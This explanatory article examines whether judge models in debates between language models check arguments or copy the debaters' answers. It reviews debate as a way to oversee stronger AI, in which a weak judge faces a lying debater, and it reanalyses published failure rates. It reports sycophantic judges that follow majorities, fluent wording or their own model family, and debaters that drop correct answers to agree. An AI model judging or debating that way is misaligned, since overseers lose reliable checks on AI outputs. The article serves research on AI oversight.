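# Judge models in AI debate: do they check the arguments or copy the debaters' answers?

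## What a judge does in a debate between AI models

In a debate between AI models, which researchers usually call multi-agent debate, two or more language models (the debaters) answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and reply to them. The system then returns a single final answer. Many designs add a judge, a model that does not take part in the debate but reads the transcript and decides the final answer. A debate that ends this way is centralised. In a decentralised debate, which has no judge, the final answer comes from the debaters' consensus or a majority vote among them.

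The debaters are often copies of the same model. They can still disagree because a language model picks its words partly at random, so two copies can reason differently about the same question.

### One question, step by step

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, used this problem from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Each face of a cube has a positive integer written on it. Each corner is labeled with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there, and the corner numbers add up to 1001. What is the sum of the six face numbers: 18, 13, 1001 or 31?

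The answer is 31. The eight corner products add up to the product of three sums, one for each pair of opposite faces. Since 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, the pairs must add up to 7, 11 and 13.

In a hypothetical centralised debate over this problem, two debaters first answer the question without seeing each other's work. Debater 1 factorises 1001 and answers 31. Debater 2 also factorises 1001, but reports only the largest prime factor and answers 13.

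In each round that follows, the system pastes each debater's reply into the other's prompt and asks for an updated answer. Debater 2 may correct its mistake and switch to 31, Debater 1 may adopt Debater 2's answer of 13, or both may keep their answers. Tillmann found in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) that almost every design fixes the maximum number of rounds in advance.

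Finally, the judge receives the question and the transcript and returns a verdict. If both debaters have settled on 31, a judge that repeats their answer is right. If one debater is still at 31 and the other at 13, the judge has to choose between them. It may do so by redoing the factorisation or by picking the reply that reads better, and the verdict alone doesn't show which it did. If both debaters have settled on 13, the judge has to disagree with both to reach a correct verdict.

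### Debates that end without a judge

A decentralised debate runs the same way up to the last step. According to *Debate or Vote* (2025), the system typically combines the debaters' answers after the final round, for instance by returning the most common one. Two debaters who answered 31 and 13 would tie, so a vote needs a third debater or a rule for ties.

Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds, and they seldom needed a vote because the debaters almost always converged. On the cube problem, the three copies began with three different answers and all finished on 31. The experiments also compared debate with majority voting, in which several copies answer independently and the most common answer wins. On 100 arithmetic problems, debate scored 81.8% and majority voting 69.0%. On 100 grade-school word problems, debate scored 85.0% and voting 81.0%, a gap about as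 large as the error margins.

A debate can also produce an answer that no debater gave at the start. When ChatGPT and Google's Bard debated how long a download takes, their opening answers were 120 and 100 minutes, both wrong. ChatGPT reached the correct answer, 160 minutes, after reading Bard's flawed solution.

Debaters can still converge on a wrong answer. Du and colleagues called their debaters "agreeable" and suspected that this came from training models to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. Prompts that made the debaters more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. One of their failed debates shows how agreeable debaters can lose a correct answer. The question asked how many toys an hour a fifth factory worker makes, and the correct answer is 18. After two rounds, one debater had reached 18, through rather garbled reasoning, and the other had reached 7. A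 round later, both said 3.6. A vote on the final answers would give 3.6, and so would a judge that could only choose between them. A judge that could use the whole transcript would at least see the 18, but it would still need a reason to prefer it.

### A judge that runs the debate

Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, gave the judge control over the debate as well as the verdict. They were worried that once a single model is confident of an answer, asking it to reflect rarely produces a new thought, even when the answer is wrong. So they built in disagreement. One debater takes the affirmative side, and the other takes the negative side and is told that it disagrees with the affirmative's points and must give its own reasons and answer.

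The judge works in two modes. After each round, it decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution, and if so, it ends the debate. If the debate reaches its limit of three rounds first, the judge extracts a final answer from the whole history. In one example, the debaters are asked how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The affirmative side answers 3, while the negative side answers 4 because the trip around the large circle adds a turn. The judge accepts 4 and gives the same reason.

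On 200 arithmetic puzzles written to mislead intuition, GPT-3.5 alone answered 26.0% correctly, a majority vote over several of its independent answers got 29.5%, and the judged debate got 37.0%. Those figures don't separate the judge's contribution from the debaters'. A translation experiment by Liang and colleagues comes closer to separating them. They tried GPT-3.5 and the weaker Vicuna-13b in each role and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic quality measure. A stronger judge raised the score by 0.5 points with Vicuna debaters and by 1.2 with GPT-3.5 debaters. Stronger debaters raised it by 3.3 points with the Vicuna judge and by 4.0 with the GPT-3.5 judge. At least for translation with these older models, stronger debaters improved the results much more than a stronger judge did.

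Translations also scored higher when the judge could stop the debate whenever it chose than when it had to extract an answer at a fixed round. Among the fixed rounds, scores were highest at the first.

They also noticed that a GPT-4 judge tended to side with the GPT-4 debater. In 200 debates, it chose the GPT-4 debater 136 times and the GPT-3.5 debater 52 times. When the debaters switched sides, the count was 120 to 77. The researchers took this as a sign of bias, and it may be, but GPT-4 was also the better model, so a fair judge would have picked it more often too.

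### Debate as a way to supervise stronger models

All the designs so far use debate to get more accurate answers from models that may change their minds. An earlier paper, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), proposes debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI systems see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards the winner.

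The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, which no judge could answer unaided. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent points to that half. The first debater then has to split that half in the same way, and this continues until the dispute concerns a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. A weak judge can therefore check a claim far beyond its own ability, provided the opponent always finds the flaw.

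In a debate, agreement between the debaters has no value in itself. They may choose the same answer, and Irving and colleagues stress that neither has to lie, although in their experiments they made one debater honest and the other a liar. In the main experiment, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images.

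Many later experiments with language models kept the fixed sides. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a survey by Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), describes designs in which one debater argues for the correct answer and its opponent for the most tempting wrong one. In such an assigned-sides debate, the debaters cannot converge, so the judge always faces a disagreement. When debaters are free to change their answers, they often end up agreeing, so applying results from one setting to the other needs justification.

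### What a judge may do

The judge's job varies between debate designs. Most judges read the full transcript, but some see only a summary written by another model. Judges differ more in what they are allowed to do than in what they see.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) makes these choices explicit by modelling the proposal of Irving and colleagues as a mathematical game. In the basic version, the judge adopts the answer of whichever debater argued better. The judge may also run an experiment, an easy test of some fact about the world, before deciding. In extensions of the model, the judge can ask questions during the debate, adopt an answer by some other rule, or ignore a debate that looks suspicious.

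The powers differ most when the debaters agree on a wrong answer, as when both settle on 13 in the cube problem.

| What the judge may do | Where it occurs | If both debaters end on the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among the debaters' answers | Basic model of Kovařík and Carey | The verdict is wrong, however well the judge reasons |
| Give an answer of its own | Judges that write a synthesis, in the survey by Motger and colleagues | The judge can correct the error if it works the problem out |
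| Stop the debate or let it go on | Liang and colleagues | Another round may help, but only if the judge doubts the agreed answer |
| Break ties only | Hybrid designs in the survey by Motger and colleagues | The system never consults the judge |
| Set the debate aside | Extension in Kovařík and Carey | The judge can withhold the wrong answer but has no right one to offer |

One judge may have several of these powers. In Liang and colleagues' design, for example, the judge both ends the debate and decides the answer.

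### How common judges are

Motger and colleagues counted 151 debate designs in 141 papers, since some papers tried more than one. The papers appeared between 2023 and July 2025 and cover only text tasks and debates among AI models. The debaters decide collectively in 52.3% of the designs, and a judge decides in 39.1%. In another 4.0%, a judge steps in only if the debaters tie or fail to agree. The remaining 4.6% follow other rules, such as leaving the decision to a human user.

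That is about 59 designs with a judge in charge and six hybrids with a judge in reserve. The percentages are less exact than their decimals suggest. Since the hybrids also have a judge, we would expect about 43% of designs to have one, but the same researchers found a judge in only 38.4% when they counted roles separately. It is safe to say that roughly two in five designs have a judge.

Only 97 of the 151 designs state a rule for choosing the final answer. Of these, 46.4% use a majority vote and 13.4% have a judge weigh the arguments. Voting dominates in mathematics and logic, where answers are either right or wrong. Designers tend to use judges for work such as medical diagnosis or the assessment of texts, where it may not be possible to tally answers. This makes judges hard to study, because verdicts are easiest to score on the tasks where designers least often use a judge.

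### Sycophancy between models

Sycophancy usually refers to a chatbot telling its user what the user wants to hear, but models can also do this to one another. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines sycophancy in a debate as agreeing too much with another agent, at the expense of the model's assigned role. A sycophantic debater abandons a correct answer to agree with others who are wrong, as Debater 1 would if it gave up 31 for 13 without finding a fault in its own working. A sycophantic judge repeats the most polished or most confidently worded reply, even when that reply contains a serious mistake.

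The word "excessive" matters in this definition because agreement can be justified. Debater 2 does nothing wrong when it moves to 31 after seeing its mistake, and a judge that endorses 31 after redoing the factorisation also has a good reason to agree. A judge that endorses 31 because Debater 1 sounded sure is copying, which means adopting an answer without testing it. Both judges give the same verdict, so their scores on this question can't show which one copied.

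The two lapses can also make each other worse. If one debater gives way too easily, the judge reads a transcript in which all the debaters agree, and a judge inclined to agree then has even less reason to check the arguments. A centralised debate uses an additional model to read everything the debaters wrote, which raises the question of what its verdict adds to their answers.

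## Copying, agreeing and checking told apart

Many judges have to choose one of the debaters' answers, so their agreement with a debater doesn't show whether they checked the arguments or copied the answer. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, which used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B as debaters and judges, includes the instruction "You must select one agent's answer" in the judge's prompt. A judge that picked an answer at random, without reading the transcript, would still agree with a debater every time.

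The judge's explanation doesn't show whether it checked the arguments either. The same prompt asks for the debater the judge agrees with, then the letter of the chosen answer, and only then a brief explanation and a confidence level. A language model writes its output in order, and the researchers had switched off the mode in which Qwen3-32B reasons before it answers, so the judge gave its verdict before writing any reasons. It may have done some checking while computing the verdict, but the written explanation came too late to contribute.

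Telling a judge to check the arguments doesn't prove that it did, either. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a GPT-4o judge reads the complete transcript with instructions to go by the quality of the reasoning, not the number of votes. It outputs only the answer, so the output doesn't show whether it followed those instructions.

### What would change the verdict

A judge copies when it adopts a debater's answer because of who gave it, how many debaters gave it or how it was presented, without testing whether it is right. A judge checks when it tests the answers against the question, the arguments or outside evidence, and would have given a different verdict if the test had come out differently.

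In the cube problem, a judge that endorses Debater 1's answer of 31 over Debater 2's 13 could be copying or checking. If the debaters had swapped answers and Debater 1 had defended 13 with the same assurance, a copying judge would still have sided with Debater 1, while a checking judge would have added 7, 11 and 13 to get 31 and sided with Debater 2.

Neither definition requires the judge to be right. A judge can check the arguments and still reject a correct answer because of an arithmetic mistake, while a judge that copies a strong debater will usually be right. A judge can also check arguments about a question it couldn't answer alone, as the prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues shows. Even a judge that can't follow the mathematics may notice that one debater never answered an objection. This test is crude, since a fluent debater can always say something in reply, but the verdict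 still depends on what the debaters argued.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, GPT-5-mini rates the judge's sycophancy using a different distinction. Its instructions are to look for signs that the judge was "influenced by agent reasoning rather than making an independent judgment". But there is little reason to show a judge the debate if it is supposed to ignore the debaters' reasoning. By the definitions above, a judge that changes its mind because of a good argument is checking, provided that a bad argument wouldn't have had the same effect.

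### Four tests

An experimenter can find out what a judge's verdict depends on by changing the transcript, or asking the judge for an answer at a different time, and comparing the results.

One test removes the debaters' reasons and leaves their answers. The judge then sees only that one debater answered 31 and the other 13. If its verdicts stay the same, the reasons played no part in them. The experimenter has to compare verdicts question by question, because overall accuracy can hide changes. If ten right verdicts turn wrong and ten wrong ones turn right, accuracy stays the same even though the reasons mattered on twenty questions. Unchanged verdicts don't prove copying, because a judge that solves the cube problem itself will pick 31 with or without the debaters' working.

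The experimenter can also change how many debaters back an answer. Suppose a third debater joins and answers 13 without giving an argument. If the judge then switches from 31 to 13, it is responding to the number of debaters, because it has no new reasoning to check. If the third debater did give an argument, the judge could have a good reason to switch. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *When Debate Helps*, but on debaters rather than a separate judge. They showed the debaters one, two or three short messages supporting an answer.

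Another test replaces a debater's sound reasoning with text that doesn't support its answer, while keeping the answer, the confident tone and the length of the reply the same. A judge that was checking the reasoning should now be less willing to accept the answer, while a judge that was responding to fluency has no reason to change. The length has to stay the same because a judge might prefer long replies. Zhao and colleagues used reasoning from an unrelated question as one of their controls. They also compared correct and incorrect reasoning of equal length after deleting every mention of the answer, so that a model couldn't respond to the answer alone.

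The remaining test is to record the judge's own answer before it reads the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran assigned-sides debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 narrow questions about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. For each question, one debater defended a true statement and the other a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 both before and after reading the debate.

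The judge's answer before the debate is needed because a correct verdict afterwards may only reflect what the judge already knew. GPT-5.2 went from 84.85% correct before the debate to 90.40% after it. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Human judges, who weren't experts in the subjects, rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The humans gained from reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve and may have got worse. Comparing only the final scores would hide this, because Claude Sonnet 4 still scored much higher than the humans.

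In another version of this test, Carro and colleagues used the system prompt to give Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false general belief about the topic. After the debate, its accuracy rose from 91.41% to 93.43% with a true belief and fell from 13.13% to 8.08% with a false one. Here too, the changes partly offset each other in the average, which fell only from 52.27% to 50.75%. Reading both sides seems to have moved the judge slightly further towards what it already believed, rather than leading it to copy a particular debater or check the arguments closely.

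A judge that has just given an answer might also be less likely to change it. To avoid this, experimenters can put the question, without the transcript, to a fresh copy of the judge, as earlier debate experiments did. Either way, the comparison only shows whether the transcript changed the judge's answer. The other tests are needed to find out whether an argument, a majority or a confident tone caused the change.

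The table sets out how four simplified judges would behave in a split debate. Real judges are likely to be mixtures of them.

| Judge | Reasons removed | Backers added without arguments | Sound reasons replaced with empty ones | Own answer recorded first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts heads | Same verdict | Follows the larger side | Same verdict | Gives up its answer when outnumbered |
| Prefers the most polished reply | Has to guess | Same verdict | Same verdict, if the polish remains | Gives up its answer for a better-written one |
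| Solves the question and ignores the debate | Same verdict | Same verdict | Same verdict | Keeps its answer |
| Tests the arguments | Falls back on its own answer | Same verdict | Stops accepting the answer on those grounds | Gives up its answer only if an argument holds up |

Adding backers to an answer can distinguish a judge that picks the answer with the most backers from one that solves the question itself, but removing the reasons can't. Giving empty reasons distinguishes a judge that prefers polished arguments from one that tests them. The judge that solves the question does check the debaters' answers, since it compares them with its own, but it gets nothing from the debate that it couldn't have worked out from the question.

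### Three hard cases

On most questions, a judge that checks the arguments and then agrees with a debater may look the same as one that copies the debater's answer. If the debater is right 80% of the time, even a perfect checker will disagree with it on only one question in five.

A judge's agreement is still stronger evidence that an answer is correct if the judge has checked it. Suppose the debater is correct 80% of the time, and the judge endorses all its correct answers and rejects half of its wrong ones. The judge then endorses 90% of the answers (the 80% that are correct and 10% that are wrong), so an endorsed answer is correct in 80/90, or 89%, of cases. A judge that copies endorses every answer, so an endorsed answer is correct only 80% of the time. The value of an endorsement therefore depends on how often the judge rejects wrong answers, which an experimenter can only measure on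 questions where the debater is wrong.

A judge can also make the debaters' mistake without having read them. Given the cube problem alone, it might make Debater 2's slip and answer 13. It then reads a debate in which both debaters made the same slip, and its verdict is 13. The judge had already made the error on its own, though its verdict looks copied. If it compared the debaters' answer with its own, it did check, but against a wrong answer.

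Without a record of the judge's own answer before the debate, an observer would blame the debate for errors the judge would have made alone. In Carro and colleagues' results, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 14.74% of the questions wrongly before reading any of the debate, and 21.05% afterwards. These totals don't show how many of the early errors survived, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole 21.05% to the debaters. Making a judge less agreeable also won't correct the errors it would have made alone. Correcting those requires outside evidence or a judge that makes different mistakes.

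If a judge answered 13 both before and after the debate, the record of that question doesn't show whether it would have given up a first answer of 31. To find out, the experimenter needs questions on which the judge's first answer differs from the debaters'.

The definitions are hardest to apply when a judge rightly defers to a better-informed debater. Suppose a question has two options. On its own, the judge is right 60% of the time, and the debater is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of each of the four possible outcomes.

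| | Debater right | Debater wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 48% | 12% |
| Judge wrong | 32% | 8% |

The judge and the debater differ on 44% of questions, and the debater is right on 73% of those (0.32/0.44). If the judge knows only the two answers and how reliable each party is, its best policy is to adopt the debater's answer every time, which makes it right 80% of the time, compared with 60% if it keeps its own. This policy is sensible, but it is still copying, because the judge checks nothing and repeats all the debater's errors.

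Copying may be the best choice for a weak judge if accuracy is the only aim, though the system could then do without a judge. But a judge that copies is useless for catching the debater's errors, however accurate it is.

To do better than 80%, the judge has to get useful information from the arguments. If it examines them whenever the two answers differ, it can correct the debater on up to 12% of all questions, but it can also overrule a correct debater on up to 32%. If it catches half of those errors and wrongly rejects one in ten of those correct answers, its accuracy is 80 + 6 − 3.2, or 82.8%. If it wrongly rejects one in four, its accuracy is 80 + 6 − 8, or 78%, which is worse than copying. To beat copying in this example, the share of errors it catches has to be more than about 2.7 times the share of correct answers it rejects.

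The judge's own answer can be useful even if the judge always defers to the debater. The judge's and debater's answers agree on 56% of questions, and when they do, they are right 86% of the time (0.48/0.56). When they differ, the debater is right only 73% of the time. A system that kept both answers, not just the verdict, could send the disagreements to a person or a stronger model.

Siding with the majority can be sensible for the same reason. If three debaters are each right 80% of the time on a two-option question and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, but this falls to 80% if two of them copy the third. When debaters have read one another's answers, the majority's accuracy is probably somewhere in between, and a judge that sees three identical answers may not be able to distinguish independent agreement from copying.

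Philosophers have discussed this problem in the case of a novice who has to choose between disagreeing experts. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that agreement between people who aren't independent of one another can still add evidence. The judge that endorses every correct answer and half of the wrong ones is an example. It isn't independent of the debater, because it starts from the debater's answer, but its endorsement raises the probability that the answer is right. Agreement adds no evidence if it would have been just as likely had the answer been wrong.

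### Weighing heads against evidence

Zhao and colleagues have a formula that separates these influences. They call the step that turns the debaters' answers into a final one the readout. A judge is one kind of readout, although their own system uses a separate judge only to break ties. In their model, each candidate answer k has a weight:

weight(k) = κ × q(k) + C(k) + W(k)

The prior, q(k), is the probability the judge assigned to answer k before the debate. The prior mass, κ, is the total weight of that opinion, measured in debaters, so at κ = 1 it counts as much as one debater's answer. C(k) is the number of debaters who back answer k. W(k) is verification evidence, the extra weight the judge gives answer k after testing it, and it can't be negative. The probability that the judge will choose an answer is that answer's weight divided by the sum of all the answers' weights.

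If W is zero for every answer, the judge's decision depends only on its prior and the number of debaters who back each answer. For example, a question might have two options, with two debaters choosing the wrong one and one choosing the right one. The judge has no initial preference and a prior mass of 1, so each option starts with 0.5.

| | Prior | Backers | Weight without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
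| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Correct answer | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The wrong answer leads by 2.5 to 1.5, which gives it a probability of 62.5%. For the correct answer to overtake it, the judge has to find more than 1 unit of extra evidence in its favour. In general, the correct minority answer comes out ahead only if its advantage in verification evidence is greater than the wrong answer's lead in prior and backers combined:

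W(correct) − W(wrong) > [κ × q(wrong) + C(wrong)] − [κ × q(correct) + C(correct)]

The condition depends on the difference between the two arguments, so evidence for the wrong answer counts against the correct one. If the majority's argument receives 0.5 units, the minority's has to receive more than 1.5.

Evidence can also make the correct answer more probable without making it win. Zhao and colleagues show that its probability rises whenever its share of the new evidence is larger than its previous probability, here 37.5%. Suppose the judge finds 2 units of evidence, 1.4 for the correct answer and 0.6 for the wrong one. The weights go from 1.5 and 2.5 to 2.9 and 3.1, so the correct answer rises to 48% and still loses. With a split of 1.6 to 0.4, it wins by 3.1 to 2.9. A judge may therefore be checking the arguments to some extent even if its verdicts still match the majority.

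A judge can also overrule the majority without testing anything in the debate. Suppose its prior has a mass of 4, with 80% on the correct answer. The correct answer then has a weight of 3.2 + 1 = 4.2, and the wrong one has 0.8 + 2 = 2.8. The judge reaches the right verdict because of its prior. If 80% of the prior had been on the wrong answer, the judge would have sided with the majority by 5.2 to 1.8. Disagreeing with the majority is therefore no better proof that a judge checked the arguments than agreeing with it.

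The result also depends on which answers are candidates. For multiple-choice questions, the model includes every option, even one that no debater chose. If both debaters end on 13 in the cube problem and the judge has no preference among the four options, 13 has a weight of 2.25 and 31 has 0.25, so 31 would still win with more than 2 units of evidence. For questions with open answers, the candidates are only those that appear in the transcript, so an answer that nobody gave can't win, however strong the evidence for it. A judge that has to choose among the debaters' final answers is under the same restriction, even on a multiple-choice question. If it goes wrong because no debater still holds the correct answer, that is an inherited error and isn't evidence of whether the judge checked.

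These weights are a way to account for a verdict. Zhao and colleagues call W a "theoretical answer-level abstraction" and don't claim to have observed it inside a model, but they estimate it experimentally by finding how many bare supporting messages have the same effect as one real argument. The formula also gives a full unit to every debater who backs an answer, whether they worked it out or copied it from another debater.

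The name "verification evidence" needs some caution for the same reason. An estimate based on how far a reply moves the judge includes the effect of everything in the reply, whether a valid proof or a confident tone. A fluent but empty case for 13 could add as much to the estimated W for 13 as a sound factorisation adds to the estimate for 31. To tell these effects apart, an experimenter still has to replace the sound reasons with empty ones and see whether the judge's answer changes.

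## How adding a judge changes the rate of failed disagreements

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, published in September 2025, compared debates with and without a judge. When two models debated, adding a judge raised accuracy and lowered the reported rate of failed disagreements. When three models debated, accuracy rose slightly, but the reported failure rate went up in most comparisons. The most likely explanation for this apparent contradiction is how the researchers counted debates that never reached agreement.

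### The experiment

The debaters were Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B. They debated in groups of two or three, either all copies of one model or a mix of both, which made seven line-ups. They had to keep each explanation to 100 words, and the debates ran for five rounds.

Half of the comparisons used 1,000 randomly chosen questions from MMLU Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The other half used the 1,221 questions in the validation set of CommonsenseQA (*Learning Contextualized Knowledge Structures for Commonsense Reasoning*, 2020). Crowd workers wrote the CommonsenseQA questions to test everyday knowledge (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, *CommonsenseQA*, 2018). Each question has five options and one accepted answer. One asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, and the options are a waterfall, a bridge, a valley, a pebble and a mountain. People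 chose the accepted answer 88.9% of the time, so the debating systems, which scored between 81% and 87%, had little room to improve. The accepted answer may be debatable for some of the questions on which the systems still disagreed.

For the debates with a judge, the researchers left the debaters' prompts unchanged and used Qwen3-32B as the judge in all the main results, whichever models were debating. They adapted the judge's prompt from Liang and colleagues so that the judge had to choose from a list of the debaters' answers. If two debaters agreed, the list had only one answer.

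### How the researchers counted failures

The researchers sorted debates into four states. The examples in the table come from the cube problem, whose answer is 31.

| State | Debaters' answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive agreement (PA) | All the same and correct | 31 and 31 |
| Negative agreement (NA) | All the same and wrong | 13 and 13 |
| Positive disagreement (PD) | Different, with at least one correct | 31 and 13 |
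| Negative disagreement (ND) | Different and all wrong | 18 and 13 |

The disagreement collapse rate, or DCR, covers debates whose opening answers were in positive disagreement. It is the share of those debates that end in any state other than positive agreement:

DCR = |(NA_final + ND_final + PD_final) ∩ PD_0| / |PD_0|

Suppose 100 debates begin with one debater answering 31, which is correct, and the other answering 13. After the last round, both debaters answer 31 in 40 debates, both answer 13 in 10, and they still disagree in 50. The DCR is 60%, even though one debater still has the correct answer in 50 of the 60 failed debates.

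A judge has to choose an answer, so no debate ends in a split. If the judge picks the correct answer in 25 of the 50 split debates, the DCR drops from 60% to 35%, even though the debaters' arguments haven't changed.

### The results

In each cell, the left percentage is for debates without a judge and the right percentage is for debates with one.

| Debaters | MMLU Pro accuracy | MMLU Pro DCR | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA DCR |
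|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 66.60 → 71.10 | 62.67 → 45.78 | 83.62 → 86.65 | 81.71 → 41.27 |
| 2 Llama | 62.00 → 65.60 | 62.14 → 36.84 | 83.70 → 85.25 | 86.36 → 41.18 |
| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama | 65.80 → 72.30 | 55.31 → 41.59 | 81.00 → 86.49 | 80.41 → 35.51 |
| 3 Qwen | 72.10 → 72.80 | 31.66 → 36.36 | 85.59 → 86.08 | 43.36 → 50.00 |
| 3 Llama | 65.20 → 66.30 | 36.62 → 31.25 | 84.52 → 85.42 | 49.35 → 38.89 |
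| 2 Qwen, 1 Llama | 73.00 → 74.20 | 27.46 → 36.84 | 85.91 → 86.65 | 43.32 → 59.09 |
| 1 Qwen, 2 Llama | 70.40 → 72.30 | 33.33 → 51.28 | 84.93 → 86.40 | 51.57 → 50.00 |

With two debaters, adding a judge raised accuracy by 1.6 to 6.5 percentage points and lowered the DCR by 14 to 45 points. With three debaters, it raised accuracy by at most 1.9 points and raised the DCR in five of the eight comparisons.

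*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* concludes that the judge "helps reduce collapse" in two-debater systems, but a judge could lower the DCR without checking the arguments. The paper also attributes a judge's failures partly to sycophancy, based on a separate sycophancy score.

### What a coin toss would achieve

When two debaters still disagree, the debate counts as a failure if there is no judge, even if one of them is right. In debates where one is right, a judge that chose between their answers by coin toss, without reading the transcript, would pick the wrong one half the time. Adding this judge would therefore halve the number of failures among these debates.

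The two-debater systems with a judge had DCRs between 35.51% and 45.78%. Whether rates below 50% mean the judge did somewhat better than a coin flip depends on which debates the rates cover.

If the rates follow the formula, they cover every debate that began in positive disagreement. Some of those debates will have lost the correct answer before the judge reads them, which makes an inherited error unavoidable. In others, the debaters will have agreed on the correct answer, leaving the judge nothing to get wrong. The judge's choice only matters in the debates that are still split with a correct answer available, so:

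DCR with a judge = inherited errors + (share still split × judge's error rate)

Both shares are fractions of the debates that began in positive disagreement. Without a judge, every lasting split counts as a failure, so the DCR is just the inherited errors plus the share still split. (The debates in which the correct answer has disappeared count as failures with or without a judge.)

With two Qwen debaters on CommonsenseQA, the DCR was 81.71% without a judge and 41.27% with one. If the debates were the same in both cases, either a perfect judge or one that picked between the debaters' answers at random could have produced the lower rate.

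| | Coin-tossing judge | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| Still split | 80.88% | 40.44% |
| Inherited errors | 0.83% | 41.27% |
| DCR without a judge | 81.71% | 81.71% |
| Judge's error rate on splits | 50% | 0% |
| DCR with a judge | 41.27% | 41.27% |

The failure rate is consistent with a judge that did no better than chance, if the correct answer nearly always survived the debate, or with one that made no mistakes, if the correct answer had disappeared from about two debates in five. It is also consistent with judges of intermediate ability, but the share of errors that arose because the correct answer was already gone would differ.

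Errors in the debaters' answers also limit judges in optimisation modelling, the task of turning a practical planning problem into mathematics. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) compares a judge that selects one of two teams' solutions with a debate in which the teams revise their work together. When both initial solutions were wrong, the judge could only select a wrong one, but the debating teams could still improve theirs. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, by contrast, the debaters had a chance to correct themselves before the judge chose.

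### Which debates the judge's rate covers

With one Qwen and two Llamas on MMLU Pro, the DCR rose from 33.33% without a judge to 51.28% with one. Without a judge, the formula already counts every lasting split as a failure. A judge can turn some of those failures into successes but can't add to them, so the two DCRs must differ in the debates they cover, the formula they use, or both.

The judge probably didn't raise the rate of failed disagreements by overruling correct majorities, because accuracy in this line-up rose from 70.40% to 72.30%. That explanation would also require the researchers to have counted a correct majority as a success, contrary to the formula. Random variation from rerunning the debates with the judge is unlikely to be enough to explain such a large increase in failures alongside better accuracy.

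A difference in the denominator is a better explanation. The formula divides by the number of debates that began in positive disagreement. For systems with a judge, however, *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* also describes the DCR as how often the judge "agrees with the wrong answer when a disagreement happens with the correct answers". This could refer to disagreements that remain when the judge decides. The DCR would then be the judge's error rate on those disagreements, and would leave out inherited errors and debates that the debaters had already settled correctly.

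The published percentages fit this narrower definition closely. With two Qwen debaters on CommonsenseQA, adding a judge raised accuracy from 83.62% to 86.65%, or from 1,021 to 1,058 correct answers out of 1,221, a gain of 37. The DCR of 41.27% matches 26 errors in 63 debates, which also leaves 37 correct answers. It looks as though the judge decided 63 split debates and got 37 of them right, and the system without a judge had received no credit for any of the 63.

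The same calculation matches exactly in 11 of the 14 comparisons and comes within two answers in the other three. Two of the exact matches are weak evidence, since a DCR of 50% would fit any gain in accuracy. The counts are only inferred from rounded percentages, but this many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

The table gives the inferred counts for the two-debater systems. The last column is the average number of correct answers from tossing a coin.

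| Debaters and questions | Correct answers added | Split debates | Judge right | Coin right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen, MMLU Pro | 45 | 83 | 45 | 41.5 |
| 2 Llama, MMLU Pro | 36 | 57 | 36 | 28.5 |
| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama, MMLU Pro | 65 | 113 | 66 | 56.5 |
| 2 Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 37 | 63 | 37 | 31.5 |
| 2 Llama, CommonsenseQA | 19 | 34 | 20 | 17 |
| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama, CommonsenseQA | 67 | 107 | 69 | 53.5 |
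| Total | 269 | 457 | 273 | 228.5 |

If these counts are right, adding a judge could not lower accuracy, because the system without a judge scored zero on every unresolved debate. The rise in accuracy in all 14 comparisons would therefore be no evidence that the judge checked the arguments. Random guessing would have produced more than four-fifths as many correct verdicts as the judge did.

Overall, the judge chose correctly in 273 of the 457 split debates, or 60%. If the debates were independent, this would be about four standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. The same questions recur across the line-ups, however, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

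The judge's advantage was smallest when both debaters were copies of Qwen, like the judge. It was right in 82 of those 146 debates (56%), a result that random guessing could easily match. It was right in 61% to 62% of the debates between two Llamas and of those between Qwen and Llama. A Qwen judge may have little to add when two copies of Qwen can't settle a question, but it may be able to use its own knowledge when a Llama is involved, which it could do without considering the debaters' arguments. In the debates between Qwen and Llama, it could also have done better than chance by always siding with Qwen, if Qwen was right more often than Llama.

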